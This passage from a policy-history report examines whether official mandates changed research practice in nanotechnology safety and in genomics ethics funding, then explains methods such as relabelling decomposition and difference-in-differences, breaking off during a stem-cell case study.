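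Better instruments also complicate the case for the initiative, because they would have led to more research at the atomic scale under any label. Physicists invented the scanning tunnelling microscope in 1981 and the atomic force microscope in 1986, and these let researchers see and move individual atoms for the first time. In 1989 an IBM scientist spelled the company's name with 35 atoms. Collaboration across disciplines also began before the initiative, since Smalley had students from six departments working together in a nanotechnology programme at Rice University years earlier.

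Publication counts do little to separate these influences because, as with membranes, they include an unknown amount of renamed work. Nanotechnology accounted for more than 2.5% of scientific articles by the mid-2000s, and the number of nanotechnology articles in leading journals rose steeply after 2000.

Gallo's history gives another reason to doubt how much the label itself achieved. The National Science Foundation had been building campus research centres and leading programmes across several agencies for decades, partly because each centre added scientists who would support its budget. It might have paid for similar facilities under another name. But the lobbyist's account implies that Congress would have been less willing to give that money to physics and chemistry without an exciting theme. If so, the promise of a nanotechnology revolution brought these sciences more money, even where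 their researchers kept asking the same questions.

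## Nanotechnology safety: whether a legal mandate reached the laboratory

US officials promised that nanotechnology would bring a new industrial revolution and develop responsibly, and in December 2003 both promises became law. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) authorised four years of funding and listed eleven activities for the federal programme, including ensuring that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns "are considered during the development of nanotechnology". Nanotechnology is the closest historical parallel to AI safety, because officials promised speed and responsibility together. It also left unusually direct evidence. *Legislating the Laboratory?* (Phelps and Fisher, 2011) examined the daily decisions of a company's scientists to find out whether the two aims coexisted or competed.

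### What the law required

In *Contradictory intent?*, Fisher and Mahajan (2006) sorted the eleven activities by purpose. Seven are technical, such as paying for basic research, building shared facilities and training students. Three promote the economy by seeking American leadership, competitive industries and faster commercial use of research. Only one concerns society, and it mentions, among other things, the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Fisher and Mahajan thought this mention could be either a sensible precaution against an uncertain but grave danger or an empty concession to popular fears.

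The act sets out four ways to consider societal concerns. Agencies must fund research that identifies them, nanotechnology centres must include activities that address them, and the programme's coordinating office must arrange public discussions, such as citizens' panels. A university could take part in all three without altering an experiment. The fourth, more ambitious provision requires agencies to integrate research on societal concerns with technical research "insofar as possible". Fisher and Mahajan knew of no earlier federal programme that had done so. At a congressional hearing in April 2003, the political theorist Langdon Winner had warned against a separate ethics programme like the Human Genome Project's, which critics said had little influence on policy.

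This provision is in tension with the instruction to speed up commercial use, because researchers who consider consequences may take longer to produce anything. The act does not say which aim should take priority. Fisher and Mahajan concluded that the provision's effect would depend on the agencies, which could use it to change how laboratories worked or could reduce societal research to "a sideshow" while promoting products despite public wariness.

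The budget favoured the technical and economic aims. Congress authorised five agencies to spend about $810 million in 2005, of which the Environmental Protection Agency could receive $5.5 million, or 0.7%. The other agencies could spend some of their money on safety, but the act reserved none for it. A House committee had rejected an amendment to reserve at least 5% for research on societal and ethical implications. Congress did require annual reports on what agencies spent on societal concerns and an outside review every three years of whether they had considered those concerns adequately, so an agency that neglected them risked criticism more than a loss of funding.

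### How much money went to safety

In a summary of the 2010 budget, the National Nanotechnology Initiative reported spending over $350 million on environmental, health and safety research since 2005, including the 2010 request. The initiative's budgets since 2001 totaled almost $12 billion, of which about $2.8 billion came before 2005, by Fisher and Mahajan's figures. Safety research therefore received about 4% of the money from 2005 to 2010. Education and research on societal questions together received over $220 million, or about 2.4%. The rejected amendment would have given societal research alone roughly twice as much.

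These totals depend on which projects officials count. In February 2008 the initiative issued a safety research strategy that listed 246 projects from 2006, worth $68 million that year. The later total implies an average of about $58 million a year, even though the initiative's overall budget was growing, so the strategy probably used a broader definition of safety research. Definitions could differ because some research is useful for more than safety. For example, one of the strategy's priorities was finding ways to detect nanomaterials in biological samples, which toxicologists need but drug developers may also want.

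Critics had already questioned whether the government was doing as much as it said. At a House hearing in October 2007, the director of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) coordination office described "extensive efforts underway" (Teague, 2007, *Research on Environmental and Safety Impacts of Nanotechnology*). Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, told the same committee that there was "a continuing disparity between NNI's words and actions".

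The National Research Council's *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology*, published in December 2008, cites a government official who described the list of projects as a "snapshot" in which agencies had looked for gaps. The review's most damaging judgement, quoted in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Panel Blasts Federal Nanotech Risk Research Strategy* (2008), was that the plan "does not have the essential elements of a research strategy". A list of current projects can show that a subject is neglected without committing anyone to study it.

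In its *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009), the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office thanked the council for its report and asked for factual corrections. Five weeks later, in its *Statement in Response to NRC Report* (2009), the office said that agencies had noted the report's "substantial and important recommendations" and looked forward to working with the council.

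Some of the pressure for more safety research came from industry. In a joint statement with environmental groups, the Environmental Defense Fund's *National Research Council*, the chemical companies BASF and DuPont said they had spent three years urging the government to focus more on possible health and environmental risks. Matthew Nordan, the president of a market research firm, told a Senate committee in 2008 that the "glacial pace" of setting rules was holding back commercial use. For these companies, safety research could be a way to sell products sooner. Their lobbying could also explain safety spending independently of the act.

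Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, used the review to argue for a bill that would require a safety research plan with near-term goals. According to the American Institute of Physics, the bill would also have put a named White House science official in charge of the plan. Five years after the act, legislators were still trying to make one person responsible for it. The House passed a version in February 2009 and sent it to the Senate.

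### Five months in a nanomaterials company

Budgets cannot show whether a scientist without a safety grant thinks about risk when choosing a chemical. To observe such choices, Phelps and Fisher studied a small Colorado company they call Rocky Mountain Nanomaterials. It grew out of university research and had been making new materials by a patented process since 2002. Its staff was four PhD scientists, an operations manager and two founding executives.

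From April to August 2009, a researcher met two of the scientists individually each week and joined the weekly meetings where staff reviewed their projects. The researcher kept a notebook, recorded many of the interviews and collected documents. Phelps and Fisher then classified the influences on technical decisions as technical or societal, and as internal or external to the company. They counted commercial pressures as societal, along with ethics and safety.

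They found four societal influences: economic considerations, intellectual property, relations with the university, and environmental, health and safety issues. Economic considerations came up most often, mainly as outside pressures. Intellectual property and university relations also mattered largely for commercial reasons, since patents kept competitors out and the university was a research partner.

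Safety was the only subject that every participant raised. One new project required hydrazine, a chemical used in products from rocket fuel to pharmaceuticals. The scientists knew that the federal workplace safety regulator was looking at its toxicity, and one of them agreed to ask the largest producer how to handle it. In another project, a participant worried that the carbon in a product might overheat and set the material on fire. The staff usually mentioned wider issues, such as who would benefit from the technology or have a say in it, only when the researcher brought them up.

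The word "green" was more clearly connected to what the company chose to work on. Most of the outside economic considerations concerned renewable energy, a priority for Colorado and the federal government. "We can raise money with green," one researcher said. At a project meeting the same day, a participant asked, "How green is it when it uses nasty precursors?", referring to the chemicals used to make a material. Official language had entered the laboratory because funding came with it, and a sceptic could then use it to question the project.

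Phelps and Fisher concluded that in this company "promotion far outweighs precaution". This did not surprise them, since a start-up needs customers and investors to survive and regulators had issued few clear rules on nanomaterials. They left open whether promotion and precaution compete, because the remark about raising money suggests that the two can coexist, while the question about precursors suggests that they can conflict.

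The study is better evidence about the company's priorities than about the effect of the act. Phelps and Fisher analysed only part of their data, did not publish the counts, and had no observations from before 2003 for comparison. How often people mention a subject is also a poor measure of its influence, because a serious hazard can stop a project after one conversation. The act gives instructions to federal agencies, so it would affect a private company mainly through grants. The safety concerns that staff did raise had more immediate causes, such as the hazards of hydrazine, which chemists would have had reason to handle carefully without any nanotechnology law.

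### When the observer asks questions

The company was one site in a larger programme, the Socio-Technical Integration Research project (STIR), which Erik Fisher led at Arizona State University. CSPO's *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*, a page from the university centre that hosted the project, lists a three-year grant of $540,000 from the National Science Foundation. In *STIR*, Fisher and Guston (2012) describe a plan for ten doctoral students to enter twenty laboratories in ten countries, with each student studying two laboratories in similar fields but different places.

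As well as observing the scientists, the students used a protocol to question them about whatever decision they were facing at the time. The questions covered the goal of the work, the considerations that mattered, what the scientist could do differently and whom the results might affect. The theory was that outside influences already shape research without scientists noticing. Talking about a decision would make those influences visible, and the scientist could then choose whether to act on them. Many scientists at first denied that they had choices to make. A laboratory director told one student, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later in that study, a participant finished the exercise and said, "I guess this really is a decision!"

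Some conversations changed what people did. After a student asked about safety in a presentation, several members of a laboratory started wearing lab coats again. In an environmental engineering laboratory, a researcher dismissed a discussion of nanomaterial disposal as "a waste of time", but soon stopped putting the materials in the municipal rubbish. The researcher called a meeting on whether they were hazardous waste, and the group could not decide. The research itself changed in another case, a study of whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. Tests of the wet part of the cycle had found nothing, but the idea of testing the dry part came up during the protocol, and those tests were much more revealing.

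The project grew to 30 studies in 13 countries. In the final report, Fisher says that two-thirds of them recorded practical adjustments to procedures or research directions. The students used the protocol to structure their conversations in 22 studies, and 90% of these recorded adjustments, while none of the other eight did.

The contrast is large, but it does not come from a controlled experiment. The students chose whether to follow the protocol, and they may have followed it more readily where scientists were cooperative. They also recorded the results of their own conversations. An adjustment did not have to improve safety. One laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours, which Fisher counts as a gain in efficiency.

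A more basic difficulty is that the observer's presence could change the behavior being studied. Fisher had developed the protocol in an earlier 33-month study. According to a summary on a university page, *Nanotechnology and society*, he did not try to alter decisions in that study, yet one researcher altered several because of it. STIR can therefore show that scientists respond to regular questions, but not how much they consider society without them. The Colorado study has the same problem, though there it strengthens the main finding. If the researcher's presence led staff to talk about safety more than usual, commercial concerns would have been even more dominant without it.

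STIR provides a traceable route from the act to the laboratory. Congress called for integration, a federal agency paid for a project to test it, and students asked questions that changed some decisions. But many of the laboratories were outside the United States, where the act did not apply, so the conversations seem to have mattered more than the legal obligation. A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had "stuck", and thought the ones that lasted were connected to a graduate student's own research motivations.

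### A social scientist on the staff

Some technical facilities also hired social scientists because laboratories were expected to consider society, but being hired did not guarantee influence. Viseu (2015), in *Caring for nanotechnology?*, recounts three years as the in-house social scientist at Cornell University's nanofabrication facility. In 2003 the National Science Foundation had asked applicants for a national network of such facilities to explain how they would deal with social and ethical issues. Cornell's group promised to place social scientists in the network and won the grant. The act did not become law until that December, so the agency was probably asking for this work before Congress required it.

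At the first weekly staff meeting, a colleague introduced Viseu as the "ethics coordinator", although Viseu was a sociologist of science who wanted to study how the facility worked. When Viseu spent a night learning to use the equipment, the director decided to include the night in the annual review as public outreach. When the staff were planning videos to train visiting scientists in using the equipment safely, Viseu suggested asking the users what they found difficult. The manager replied that the staff could perhaps talk to those who were "accommodating". Viseu concluded that the facility expected its social scientist "to observe but not disturb".

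This looks like decoupling, even though the facility had hired someone and could report activity to its funder. However, this is one participant's account, and the two sides disagreed about what the job was for. The director wanted a list of social and ethical issues, while Viseu thought no one could write one in advance. The facility existed to provide equipment for other people's research, so a staff member had fewer scientific decisions to influence. STIR students had an advantage here because they regularly met individual researchers and discussed choices those researchers could make themselves. Viseu also observes that people who have failed in such posts talk about it at conferences but mostly do not publish, so published work probably makes integration look more successful than it has been.

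### Safety research as support for the technology

Officials had commercial reasons to want this work. Six days after the president signed the act, Philip Bond, an undersecretary at the Commerce Department, said the government must identify ethical and societal issues "as a business proposition". Policymakers remembered the opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Two architects of the initiative, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, had written in 2001 that social scientists might help prevent "debilitating public controversies".

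In *Too Enabling to Fail*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Surber (2025) finds a similar connection in Europe, where governments have combined regulation with codes of conduct, technical standards and public consultations that have no legal force. Surber interviewed experts, studied the organisations involved and analysed their arguments to examine how these organisations reconcile safety with innovation. Surber argues that they have come to treat nanosafety as a route to innovation. Safety research supports the expectation that nanotechnology will make the economy safer and more sustainable, and this makes the technology "too enabling to fail".

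Surber calls organisations "promissory advocates" if they mediate between interested groups, campaign for a cause and make promises about the future. Such organisations have an interest in presenting risks as manageable. The thesis also finds that voluntary tools designed to reduce uncertainty can increase it as the number of tools grows.

This is an interpretation of European policy, and it does not show that safety research lacks substance. A toxicologist who is funded because officials want to reassure the public can still find that a material is harmful. Surber's own research was part of a Swedish programme on environmental nanosafety, so nanosafety funding has supported at least some criticism of the field.

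The purpose of the funding is more likely to affect which questions researchers ask. In 2003 the campaign organisation ETC Group called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology research and products until scientists agreed on ways to monitor the risks. The act instead required officials to consider societal concerns during development, which assumed that development would continue. That assumption is compatible with studying how to handle a new material safely, but not with studying whether anyone should make it.

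## Genomics: promised medicine and the budget for ethical research

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $3 billion. Its leaders predicted that the sequence would transform medicine. They also committed to spending part of the project's budget on studying its consequences for society, and Congress later wrote that commitment into law as a percentage of the budget.

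### Competing ideas of personalised medicine

On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced a first draft of the human genome at the White House, with Francis Collins and Craig Venter, who led the public and private sequencing efforts. An accompanying statement, which BuzzFeed News quotes in *What Is Your DNA Worth?*, said that personalised genetic medicine would soon "cure diseases like Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer".

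Much of this hope rested on pharmacogenetics, the study of how genes affect people's reactions to drugs. Some patients break down a standard dose too fast for it to work, while others do so slowly enough that it may harm them. The term dates from 1959, but drug companies became intensely interested only around 1997, according to Hedgecoe's *The Politics of Personalised Medicine*. The White House announcement therefore cannot have started the enthusiasm, though it may have added to it.

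Hedgecoe and Martin, in *The Drugs Don't Work* (2003), studied pharmacogenetics when it had almost no working technology on the market. They identified two competing visions of its future and traced them into research agendas, experimental technologies, the structure of the industry and ethical debate. Hedgecoe's book describes a basic disagreement over whether pharmacogenetics was about avoiding bad reactions to drugs or discovering the genetic basis of common diseases. A company that wants to prevent bad reactions can develop a test for patients who take an existing medicine, whereas a company interested in the causes of disease has to look for genetic differences between patients and then find drugs that act on those differences.

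Early choices of this kind can be hard to reverse. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly draws on Hedgecoe and Martin to argue that people build organisations and equipment around a vision, and that alternatives nobody supports early on become "dead options". Expectations can therefore affect research even after enthusiasm has faded.

The word "personalised" exaggerated what either aim could deliver, because the tests sort patients into groups. Hedgecoe compares this to buying a small, medium or large T-shirt rather than having a suit made. He interviewed 66 people, mostly specialists in Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer, and found that those who treated patients saw the technology as much less straightforward than its promoters did. The breast cancer drug Herceptin, which doctors give only to patients whose tumours have too many copies of a certain gene, became one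 more treatment for clinics to compare with others and pay for.

Some of the evidence promoters cited was also weak. In 1995 researchers reported that Alzheimer's patients with a gene variant called APOE4 responded less well to the drug Tacrine. Most experts rejected the result, but *Pharmacogenetics as Alien Science* (Hedgecoe, 2006) found that review papers kept citing it, which helped create expectations of personalised medicine.

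In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) describes how press releases add to the confidence that Brown and Michael had noticed in people further from the laboratory. The best example is a January 2000 release from the parent company of Celera Genomics, Venter's firm. A legal notice below the main story warned investors that there was "no precedent" for Celera's business plan.

Brown thinks new fields can hardly avoid exaggeration, since they have to attract money and allies before they have results. The harm comes later. A woman in a discussion group for people with Parkinson's disease said of new breakthroughs, "You hear about it and then it's gone." Researchers suffer too, because their funding swings between excess and shortage when a more modest promise might have brought steadier support. Brown also argues that nobody can measure hype by subtracting a technology's real worth from what people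 expect of it, because its worth depends on those expectations. This argument is persuasive while a technology is new, but a forecast with a date can be checked once the date has passed.

### Where the money went

Drug companies backed the promise of genomics with money. Hedgecoe cites an estimate by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers that large firms were directing 10–20% of their research budgets to genomics, or $4–8 billion a year. The figures are rough, and firms may have counted older work as genomics. The investment bank Lehman Brothers reported that a company needed to spend about $100 million a year just to take part. A research director who doubted the promise could still decide to spend that much to keep up, much as sceptical membrane researchers had reason to join their new field. Governments spent far less on pharmacogenetics itself; Britain, for example, set aside £4 million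 for it in 2003.

The best-known figure for public money comes from *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?* (2016), by Joyner, Paneth and Ioannidis. They found that about $15 billion of the $26 billion that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on outside research, or 58%, went to projects matching search terms including "gene", "genome", "stem cells" and "regenerative medicine". They also counted papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Between 1974 and 2014, the annual number of papers on all subjects rose by 410%, while the number identified with "genome" rose by 2,127%. Between 1994 and 2014, the total rose by 175%, compared with 874% for gene therapy and about 750% for stem cells. They concluded that many scientists either believed in these topics or felt compelled to work on them.

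The search behind the 58% figure would also pick up a study of muscle or infection that measured the activity of a few genes, because genes are involved in most of biology. The result depends heavily on the search terms, since papers identified with "genome" alone made up only about 5% of PubMed in 2014. The 58% figure also covers only one year, so it cannot show that NIH moved money towards genetics after the promises began. The paper counts do show a change over time, but better sequencing machines would have produced more genetic research even if politicians had said nothing.

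Funding that followed a particular speech is easier to identify, but there was much less of it. In his January 2015 State of the Union address, President Obama announced a Precision Medicine Initiative. According to *Building towards precision medicine*, it was worth $215 million, including $200 million in new spending for NIH. That was less than 1% of the agency's funding for outside research.

Hermosilla and Lemus (2016), in *Scientific Support for Genetically-Targeted Therapies*, used a stronger method to test whether drug companies followed the science or the hype. They compared diseases for which genome-wide association studies had found genes with diseases for which they had not. These studies search the DNA of many people for variants that are more common in those with a disease. From 2006 to 2010, companies began looking for more new treatments for the diseases with known genes, but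 after 2010, new genetic findings no longer led to additional attempts. Hermosilla and Lemus interpreted this as hype followed by disappointment, because clinical trials had not shown that the genetic approach was better. They also pointed out that competition gives companies a reason to invest too early, since the first to succeed gains most.

The comparison is good evidence that companies changed their research, but it measures their response to scientific papers, not to speeches. Hermosilla and Lemus also analysed the tone of news coverage, which does not fit their explanation well. Enthusiasm fell from a peak in 2000 until 2010, including the years when companies were responding most strongly, and recovered just as they stopped. A later version of their paper, *Therapeutic Translation of Genomic Science* (2017), gave more weight to biology. It found that more genetic knowledge was associated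 with more new drug projects for less complex diseases, but found no significant association for the most complex ones. This suggests that companies were partly responding to how useful the science was.

### The gap between research and drugs

The change in research did not bring the promised rush of new medicines. Nightingale and Martin (2004), in *The myth of the biotech revolution*, compared research spending with several measures of output and found that output had not kept pace. They concluded that medical biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as earlier technologies had, and that governments were basing policy on wildly optimistic expectations. A year after the genome was completed, it was too early to judge what genomics would eventually achieve, but they could test the claim that biotechnology was already bringing rapid change.

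Longer records show a similar pattern. Munos (2009), in *Lessons from 60 years of pharmaceutical innovation*, examined about 1,200 drugs approved in the United States since 1950 and found that companies' output had been essentially constant despite record investment. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reports that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Genomics cannot have caused most of this decline, which began decades before the genome project. The figures show only that genomics had not reversed it by 2010.

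The trend changed around 2010, when approvals began to rise modestly relative to spending. Pammolli and colleagues (2020) discuss the possibility that companies needed time to absorb the new biology, and point to progress in cancer research. The OECD adds that the newer drugs tend to have fewer eligible patients, so a count of approvals may overstate the benefit to public health.

In 1999 Collins imagined a young smoker in 2010 who quits after learning that his genes multiply his risk of lung cancer by six. Joyner and Paneth, in *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (2019), report that nobody had found a gene with so large an effect, and that a review of 18 studies had found no evidence that telling people their genetic risk changes their behaviour. Most common diseases turned out to involve hundreds of gene variants that together explain little of who falls ill. Joyner and Paneth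 do credit genomics with better diagnosis of rare diseases and promising gene therapies for a few of them. Collins had also allowed more time for some predictions, and in 2000 he expected a "complete transformation" of treatment in perhaps 15 or 20 years.

Joyner and Paneth also argue that problems such as obesity, mental illness and opioid addiction "have taken a back seat" to genomics. This is the most serious charge against the rhetoric, because it would mean that promises about genomics had displaced other research. But they give no figures for how much funding those subjects received before and after the genome project, so the displacement is plausible but unmeasured. There is better evidence of change within drug companies. Speakers quoted in the National Academies' *The Current Landscape* said that firms had adopted genomic strategies for discovering drugs, but that these had mostly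 not reached late-stage development.

### A fixed share for ethics

The ethics programme began with a remark by James Watson, the genome project's first director at NIH. At a press conference in October 1988, he announced that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society. The subject was hard to avoid because eugenics had been used to justify forced sterilisation in the United States and had inspired the perpetrators of the Holocaust. The programme became known as ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications".

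*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how the announcement became a budget rule. NIH's genome centre first gave the programme 3% of its budget and raised this to 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, which ran the American project jointly with NIH, had planned no such share until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989, after which it spent 3%. In 1993 Congress made the NIH centre's existing share permanent by requiring it to spend "not less than 5 percent".

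Spending on ethical research grew with the budget for genomics. NIH's genome centre spent $1.57 million on its programme in 1990. By the end of the 1999 financial year it had spent more than $58 million in total, and the Department of Energy had spent another $18.2 million. In 2021 the NIH programme received $23 million, or 5.26% of the genome institute's budget for outside research. The share had stayed between 5.1% and 5.4% since 2018, so officials were treating the legal minimum as roughly the right amount.

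The law did not cover the Department of Energy. In 2000 a review recommended that the department employ more than one person on its programme, but the department eventually closed it. The contrast with NIH suggests that the legal requirement mattered, although the department may have had less reason to continue once the genome was finished.

Most of the money went to academic research. By September 1991 NIH had funded 25 grants and ten conferences, on subjects such as privacy, genetic testing and discrimination by insurers and employers. From 2004 it also paid for specialised research centres. In 2020 it spent about $4 million, or 18% of the programme's budget, on training. Dolan and colleagues say that before the programme began there was "virtually no literature" on the social effects of new technologies, apart from some narrow studies. Scholars in the field have since produced thousands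 of articles and books.

Other governments copied the arrangement. The Netherlands earmarked 4% of a €189 million genomics budget for similar research in 2001, and Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology have set aside 2–5%. The US nanotechnology act of 2003 adopted the idea of funding such research but did not guarantee it a percentage of the budget.

### Whether the ethics programme changed genomics

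Watson may not have wanted the programme to influence the science. The law professor Lori Andrews reported hearing him say at a meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Her account is second-hand, she later fell out with the genome centre, and Watson may have been joking. Other participants and observers described the programme as a political concession he was willing to make.

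The dispute that led Andrews to leave is better evidence, because it shows what happened when the ethicists and the centre disagreed. From 1989 a working group of outside experts had advised the programme, set up task forces and proposed policies. Andrews became its chair in 1995. Early in 1996 Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned in protest at interference with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing its opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy". He and a colleague at the Department of Energy then commissioned a review, which recommended replacing the group with a committee to coordinate grants. The remaining members resigned.

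Dolan and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this. Collins may have wanted to remove a group whose agenda differed from his, or the review may have moved the group's policy work to bodies better placed to do it, such as an advisory committee to the health secretary. Either way, the group lost its role while the research money continued. The law protected a percentage of the budget but did not give the people who spent it any say over genomics.

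Critics also argue that the source of the money affected what ethicists studied. Some feared that scholars who depended on the genome project would be reluctant to criticise it, or would examine how people used genetic tests rather than the project itself. A review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses among the grants, though it suggested that the type of grant might explain this. Ethicists also risked exaggerating a technology's prospects, because studying one that doesn't yet exist means assuming that it will work. Hedgecoe argues in *Bioethics and the reinforcement of socio-technical expectations* that such writing strengthened expectations of pharmacogenetics.

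Defenders reply that the programme created a profession and informed the law. Dolan and colleagues credit it with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, and to a 1996 law under which a genetic test result alone did not count as a pre-existing condition for health insurance. They also trace how research from the programme informed a government advisory committee's report, which became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case that ended Myriad Genetics' patents on human genes. These decisions had many causes, and Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds. But in the Myriad case they identify the people and documents linking the research to the decision, and most claims about how words influence research lack that detail.

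Dolan and colleagues also list effects on genomic research itself. The programme's scholars helped to improve consent forms, write NIH's rules for sharing genetic data and decide when researchers should tell participants about their results. The programme therefore did influence research practice, because these changes affect how scientists recruit people and handle their DNA. There is much less evidence that it influenced which questions geneticists asked or how fast they sequenced the genome. In 2005 the programme's own advisers still listed closer integration with genomic research as a "persistent challenge".

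A fixed share of a budget is therefore a dependable way to create a field of research, because it pays for posts and training every year regardless of who is in charge. But a share of money does not include the powers that the field needs to change the science beside it, and neither does a share of computing power, such as OpenAI later pledged to safety research. The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews, called the split of 95% for sequencing and 5% for studying its consequences "particularly absurd" and asked, "What about 50:50?" An equal share would have paid for far more research, but Collins could still have vetoed the anthology.

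## How to tell a change in research from a change in words

Papers on membranes, nanotechnology and the genome multiplied after officials began using those terms, but no one could tell from the counts alone how much of the research was new. Economists and sociologists have methods for distinguishing new work from relabelled work, and for separating the effect of an announcement from the effects of other events. These methods work best when one sudden decision affects some laboratories and leaves many similar ones unaffected. Such cases are rare in AI safety, so it matters which parts of the problem each method can solve.

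### Why the order of events is not enough

Research that changes after an announcement may not have changed because of it. A new model or a scandal may have prompted both the announcement and the change. This is hard to rule out in AI because companies release new models so often that almost any speech comes soon after one.

The research may also have changed first, and the rhetoric may have followed. Publication delays can hide this reverse causation, since a paper that appears after a speech may report experiments that began long before the speech.

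Research may also change before an announcement because managers anticipate it and act early. In that case, the decision behind the announcement did change the research, but comparing the periods before and after the public date will understate the effect, because the earlier period already contains some of it. Readers cannot tell anticipation from reverse causation using published papers alone, but they sometimes can with minutes, emails and dated job advertisements, which record what managers knew when they acted.

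### Splitting a count into work and labels

Relabelling is a problem of measurement, and a simple formula helps with it:

labelled papers = relevant papers × share labelled

A search for a term can find more papers because there is more research on the subject or because more of the papers use the term. Suppose 500 papers in one year study how to prevent harm from AI systems, and 20% of them use the phrase "AI safety". A search for the phrase finds 100. Funders then adopt the phrase, and two years later there are 550 papers on the subject, whether or not they use the phrase. Now 40% use it, so the search finds 220. The field seems to have more than doubled, but the amount of research has grown by only 10%.

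If the labelling share had stayed at its old level, the additional research would have contributed 10 of the 120 extra labelled papers (50 × 0.2 = 10). The other 110 come from the higher share, since 550 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 110. This split depends slightly on which share is applied to the 50 additional papers, which were also more likely to carry the label. Applying the new share to them would attribute 20 papers to more research and 100 to labelling. Using ratios avoids this choice. Research grew by a factor of 1.1 and the labelling share by a factor of 2, which together give the 2.2-fold rise in the count.

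The formula works only if every labelled paper is relevant. Once a label attracts money, some authors will apply it to work it doesn't describe, much as nanotechnology directories listed many firms with no nanotechnology capability. An analyst has to count those papers and subtract them before applying the formula.

Relevant papers are hard to count without relying on how they are labelled. Someone has to read a sample from each period and classify the papers by what the researchers did, such as which models they tested and what they measured. Hiding the titles and dates helps keep newer vocabulary from swaying the readers. Searching for the names of technical methods takes less work, but those names change too. The readers also need a fixed definition of safety research. People disagree about whether it includes research on bias, so it is safest to repeat the count with a narrow and a broad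 definition and check whether the conclusion holds under both.

Even a large change in vocabulary doesn't show whether the research itself changed. *The Grand Challenges Discourse* (Kaldewey, 2017) traces how scientists and officials increasingly replaced talk of "problems" with talk of "challenges". Among almost 54 million publications from 1966 to 2016, about 439,000 had a form of "problem" in the title and 141,000 had a form of "challenge". Kaldewey asks whether the language of "grand challenges", meaning large social goals such as tackling climate change, is "only an indicator, or also a factor" in how science is changing. Funding programmes and organisations have adopted this language, so it could influence work in laboratories. But Kaldewey leaves its effect on researchers' behaviour to later studies, and counting title words could not have measured that effect.

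### Comparing with groups that the announcement did not affect

Better counts still leave the problem of common causes. Difference-in-differences deals with some of them by using a comparison group. Suppose a government tells one institute to drop a topic, and the topic's share of the institute's papers falls from 20% to 5%. At similar institutes that received no instruction, the share falls from 20% to 15%, perhaps because the topic is going out of fashion. The calculation is:

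effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

effect = (5 − 20) − (15 − 20) = −15 + 5 = −10 percentage points

A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole 15-point fall to the instruction, including five points that the institute would probably have lost anyway. The method also accounts for permanent differences between institutes, because it compares each group with its own past.

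The result depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the instruction, the affected institute's share would have changed by as much as the others' did. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. One way is to repeat the calculation with a placebo date, as if the instruction had come two years earlier. The answer should be close to zero. If the affected institute's share had already fallen from 28% to 20% in the two years before the instruction while the others stayed at 20%, the placebo "effect" would be −8 points, and most of the later fall might be the same decline continuing.

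An event study extends this check by estimating the gap between the groups separately for each year before and after the announcement. If the gap is steady for years and widens just after the announcement, that is good evidence of an effect. If it widens six months before, anticipation or reverse causation becomes more likely. Even a steady gap beforehand does not rule out a second event that affected only the same institute at the same time, such as the arrival of a new director.

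The comparison group must also be unaffected by the instruction. If researchers leave the affected institute and take the topic to one of the others, the calculation will overstate the loss, because some of the research has moved rather than stopped. If the other institutes treat the instruction as a hint and drop the topic too, the calculation will understate the loss. Both are likely in AI safety, where researchers move between companies, governments and universities and all hear the same speeches.

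Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether research has changed. If the institute publishes 20 papers a year, a fall from 20% to 5% means three fewer papers, which could be chance. To check, an analyst can treat each comparison institute as if it had received the instruction and see how often a change that large appears. But with only five comparison institutes, the institute that received the instruction would show the largest change one time in six even if the instruction had no effect.

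### Stem cells after the 2000 election

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) uses difference-in-differences to study a US government attempt to restrict one kind of research. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, by a method that required human embryos. In August 2000, under President Clinton, NIH invited grant applications for research on the cells. The Bush administration put the applications on hold in early 2001. That August, President Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines, but not for creating new lines or studying them. The policy did not restrict private or state money.

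To avoid relying on keywords, Furman and colleagues counted the papers that cited any of 16 early papers an NIH report had identified as important. They reasoned that anyone who built on this work would have to cite at least one. For comparison, they used 51 important papers on RNA interference, a technique for switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both subjects, both took off in 1998, and the government introduced no new policy on RNA interference. Laboratories did not use both techniques, so scientists were unlikely to switch from one to the other.

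The study then compared American and foreign papers in each field, before and after 2001. The foreign papers controlled for changes in the worldwide popularity of stem cell research, and the papers on RNA interference controlled for any general decline in America's share of biology.

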